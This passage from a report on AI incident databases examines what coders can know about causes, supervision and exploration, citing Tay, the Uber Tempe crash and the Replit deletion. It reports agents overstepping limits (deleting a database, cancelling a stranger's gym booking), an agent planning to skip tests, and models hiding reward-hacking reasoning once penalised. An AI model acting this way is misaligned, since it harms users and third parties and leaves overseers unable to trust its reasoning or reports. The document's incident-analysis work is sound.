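| What could the supervisor see, and when? | Unknown | Known to a fraction of a second | Unclear |
| How could the supervisor intervene? | By taking Tay offline | With the wheel and brake | Unclear |
| How did the developer judge behaviour in training? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

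The Uber column is the fullest because investigators had detailed recordings. A GMF coder could mark the software's failure to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk as "known". For Replit, outsiders know the instruction and the result but little about how one led to the other. The last row is empty for all three incidents, even though a government agency spent more than a year investigating the Uber crash.

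The reason for an action is the hardest fact to establish. Wang and colleagues told their coders to rely on observable evidence in the reports and not to infer intentions or mental states. This rule is sensible for getting coders to agree, but those who follow it will rarely be able to record exploration, even if a scheme offers the label. An action is exploration only if the system chose it partly for the information it would provide.

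An experiment could sometimes supply the missing reason without relying on the agent's own explanation. For example, investigators could restore the agent that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list to the moment before the cancellation and run it 100 times, then run it another 100 times with a note stating exactly what the booking system allows. To use invented numbers, if the agent cancels the booking in 60 of the first runs and 10 of the second, it was mostly acting to find out what the system allowed. If it cancels in 60 of both, it was probably trying to get its user into the class.

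### What Ezell and colleagues would collect

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell and two colleagues describe what investigators would need after an agent causes harm. They divide possible causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as an unclear task; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad decision or carries out an action incorrectly. They match these causes with three types of evidence: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

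Their list covers much of what a coder would need for the 2016 problems, though they did not design it for that purpose.

| Fact needed | Evidence they propose | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system was learning | A change log for each version, with its training data, feedback and learning methods | Whether training used this particular event |
| Why it chose the action | Full inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning | The real reason, if the written reasoning is misleading |
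| The objective or instruction | User and system prompts, training documentation | What the user wanted but never wrote down |
| The state without the action | The state of each tool before, during and after | Anything that would have changed later anyway |
| What the supervisor could see and do | Timestamps, tool errors, some permissions | The supervisor's screen, attention, other duties and means of stopping the agent |
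| How the developer judged training | Records of feedback and learning methods | A more careful judgement for comparison |

The reasoning a model writes before acting can be very informative, as when an OpenAI agent wrote down its plan to skip tests. But this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also cites research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about reward hacking, and some models learned to hide the behaviour. Investigators may therefore be unable to tell from the logs alone whether an agent was exploring. The proposal includes the model version, settings and system access they would need to rerun the agent.

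Side effects are easier to identify from the evidence for deletions than for gradual harm, because it is simpler to work out what would have happened otherwise. Even a complete log of a teenager's video recommendations wouldn't show how much the teenager would have slept without them.

The framework's largest gap is human supervision. It borrows from an aviation scheme in which unsafe supervision is one of four levels of causes, but nearly all the evidence it proposes is about the agent. In the Tempe investigation, the same list would have covered the car's changing classifications of the pedestrian but not the operator's glances at her phone.

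Wang and colleagues would fill part of that gap. They argue that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records:

- how autonomously an agent was running
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm

Both CSET code sets in the AI Incident Database have a field for autonomy, so the criticism that incident records omit it is not entirely right. But CSET stopped coding in June 2024, before the Replit deletion, so the criticism is fair for most recent agents. Recording the number of actions since the last human input would be especially useful, because it would distinguish an agent that deletes a database immediately after a request from one that does so 40 steps later. Even these fields would not show whether a supervisor was paying attention.

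### How much is missing from the records

Pittaras and McGregor reported that coders marked 48.68% of their GMF labels for the first 41 incidents as known and 51.32% as only potential, depending on how confident they were in each label.

Coders were probably less certain about technical causes than that even split suggests, because the total includes labels for what each system was meant to do, which coders nearly always know. The published averages imply about 304 labels: 49 for goals, 100 for methods and 155 for failures. About 156 of them were only potential. If coders knew every goal, those 156 made up 61% of the labels for methods and failures. In that case, even if all 100 method labels were only potential, at least 56 of the 155 failure labels, more than a third, were too.

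In a worked example from Pittaras and McGregor, a coder labeled an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" post in Arabic as "attack them". The coder looked up two earlier incidents with translation software, considered what experts know about languages with little training data, and chose the labels "distributional bias" and "limited training data". Both are plausible, but they rest on resemblance to the earlier incidents and on general knowledge, not on evidence from inside Facebook. A mistaken label could also mislead the coder of the next translation incident, who would consult this one.

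The Agent Incident Registry has similar gaps even though Kumar and colleagues designed it to record how agents fail:

| Information | Records | Share of 487 |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not report how controls performed | 390 | 80% |
| The agent's access to tools is unknown | 487 | 100% |
| The AI system's role in causing the event is debatable | 113 | 23% |

The first row matters most for human supervision. A report that doesn't mention an approval step doesn't show that there wasn't one, so Kumar and colleagues correctly record such cases as unknown. They also left the performance of controls out of their statistics because the remaining 97 records are too few and too selective. Successful controls seldom make the news, so those records could easily make controls look less effective than they are.

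When an agent's access to tools is unknown, side effects are hard to identify because it is hard to say what the agent disregarded without knowing what it could reach. The registry also has too little information to analyse whether actions were reversible, one of the facts Wang and colleagues want databases to record.

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields of three public databases. The only fields they could list under the cause of harm were the AI Incident Database's fields for intent, type of harm, near misses and uneven effects on different groups, none of which describes how a system failed. They recommended recording each retraining and each change to a dataset, which would help a coder decide whether a system like Tay had learned from its users.

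### What the database's editors can and cannot find out

Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database or work on its code sets, distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. A fact is unavailable if outsiders can't get it, such as the design of a company's model, and unattainable if nobody can, such as the contents of deleted logs. Even the developer may not know everything about a system, since customers can modify it or connect it to other software.

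One Tesla braked unexpectedly on a highway, and another mistook something for a traffic signal. These are different failures with different remedies, but reports on such accidents often omit the technical details that would distinguish them, so several crashes may look alike to editors. Systems also change, so an incident that lasts for months can involve several versions of a model, each with its own faults.

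Better instructions reduce disagreement between coders but don't eliminate it. CSET repeatedly refined its definitions and examples, but its coders still disagreed, partly because of their cultural and personal experience. Paeth and colleagues think incident collection should continue despite these problems, since aviation and cybersecurity also work with incomplete information. They recommend recording the uncertainty, as GMF does.

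Good agreement between coders wouldn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of incidents on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder applies a label to 10% of incidents at random, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly because neither applies it. Actual agreement of 95% would give a kappa of about 0.72. The study's kappas were high, at 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

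These values show that the coders read the reports in much the same way, but the reports could still be wrong. Two people who read the press coverage of Tay would probably both conclude that users had changed its behaviour, although outsiders who examined the tweets found little evidence of this. The same caution applies to MIT's automated labels, because the underlying reports vary in quality and detail.

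### Whether new labels would help

Adding labels for unsafe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight would at least let coders record clear cases. It might also prompt them to look for evidence they would otherwise ignore, such as whether a system was still learning.

Without better evidence, though, many of the new labels would be guesses. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, 20 of which involve unsafe exploration. The reports contain enough detail to decide 200 incidents, including 4 of the 20. For the other 800, coders who have to choose yes or no rely on hints, such as a report that an agent "tested" something. They correctly identify 8 of the remaining 16 cases but also apply the label to about 24 (3%) of the 784 incidents that don't involve unsafe exploration.

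| Choices open to coders | Labelled as exploration | Correctly labelled | Recorded as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| Yes, no or unknown | 4 | 4 | 800 |

When coders can answer only yes or no, they find more of the real cases, but two thirds of their labels are wrong, and nobody can tell which. When they can also answer "unknown", a reader knows that the true number is between 4 and 804. That range is very wide, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty. The 4 cases among the 200 settled incidents also suggest a rate of 2%, which is correct in this example. In practice, the settled incidents would not be typical, because investigators spend most of their time on deaths and other serious harm.

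Databases would therefore be more useful if they recorded the underlying facts, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. A coder could record whether the system was updating its weights, what instruction it had been given and whether a person could have stopped the action. Researchers could then apply their own definition of exploration or side effect, and change it later without rereading every report. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) says its criteria for new code sets should ensure that the sets help to categorise incidents accurately. Factual fields seem more likely to do that than labels that coders mostly have to guess.

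Most of the facts would have to come from developers and the companies that deploy their systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators, since the logs can contain private conversations and trade secrets. Storage costs and privacy limit how long companies keep logs. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing.

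A thirty-day retention period is often too short. The news story about the gym booking appeared 102 days after the incident. If the same default still applied and nobody had asked for an extension, Anthropic's copy of the exchange would have been deleted about ten weeks before the story appeared. The user's own log, if he kept one, would then be the only way to settle the disputed order of events.
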